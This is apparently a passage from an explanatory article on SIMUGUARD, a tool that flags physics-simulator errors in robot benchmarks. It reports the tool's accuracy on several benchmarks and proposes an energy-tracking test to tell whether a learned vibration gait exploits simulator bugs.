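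The repair also brought the ranking of five policies closer to their ranking on a real robot, raising the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.97. The evidence is encouraging but weak because some policies differed by only one success in 100 trials.

### How often SIMUGUARD is wrong

On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible. They found nothing implausible in 20 difficult clips that SIMUGUARD hadn't confirmed as errors. SIMUGUARD did much worse on two other benchmarks, where one of the researchers checked the flags and found a real error in only 26% of the flagged trials on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo.

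SIMUGUARD missed an error in one of the 200 unflagged trials that the researcher checked. But unflagged trials are much more common than flagged ones, so even a low rate can mean many missed errors. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the tool catches 84% of the trials with errors on RoboLab. They recommend using it to choose which trials a person should check, not to decide automatically.

They also tested two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, where errors were rarer and objects left contacts more slowly. Only 7 of 700 trials contained an error, and no object left a contact faster than 1.6 m/s. But in LIBERO, one of the two benchmarks, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions had objects partly inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s. These objects came to rest before the robot moved, so this barely affected the scores.

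### Testing a vibration gait in the same way

SIMUGUARD's method could probably be adapted to a suspected vibration gait, though its current tests would miss many exploits. For example, if the 1 g body had reached 0.5 m/s by falling, it would leave the floor at 0.75 m/s. SIMUGUARD would discard this event because the body leaves at no more than 1.5 times its falling speed, even though its energy has more than doubled.

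A test for gaits would do better to track energy over whole cycles of the movement:

free energy = change in the robot's energy − work done by its motors

The robot's energy includes its motion, its height and any energy stored in springs. Stationary ground can't add energy over a full cycle, so a result that stays above zero points to a simulator error.

Researchers could then replay the recorded commands and change one setting partway through, such as the timestep (with the control rate unchanged) or the speed at which the solver separates bodies. They would have to limit the comparison to the first few shakes after the change, because small differences soon add up. Zhou and colleagues replayed 197 successful trials that had no flagged errors in the repaired engine, and 27 failed, apparently because the robot's movements had drifted from the recording.

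The next step would be to let the policy choose its own commands under the new setting, with an ordinary walking policy as a control. If the shaking robot then stops travelling and its free energy disappears, while the walker keeps its speed, the shaking was very probably a simulator exploit.

The energy test would not detect a friction error that added no energy, so running the gait in a second engine would still be worthwhile. The researchers who tested the learned simulators first checked that a policy already known to walk could also walk in their MuJoCo model. Without that check, a gait could fail in the second engine simply because the new model of the robot was wrong.
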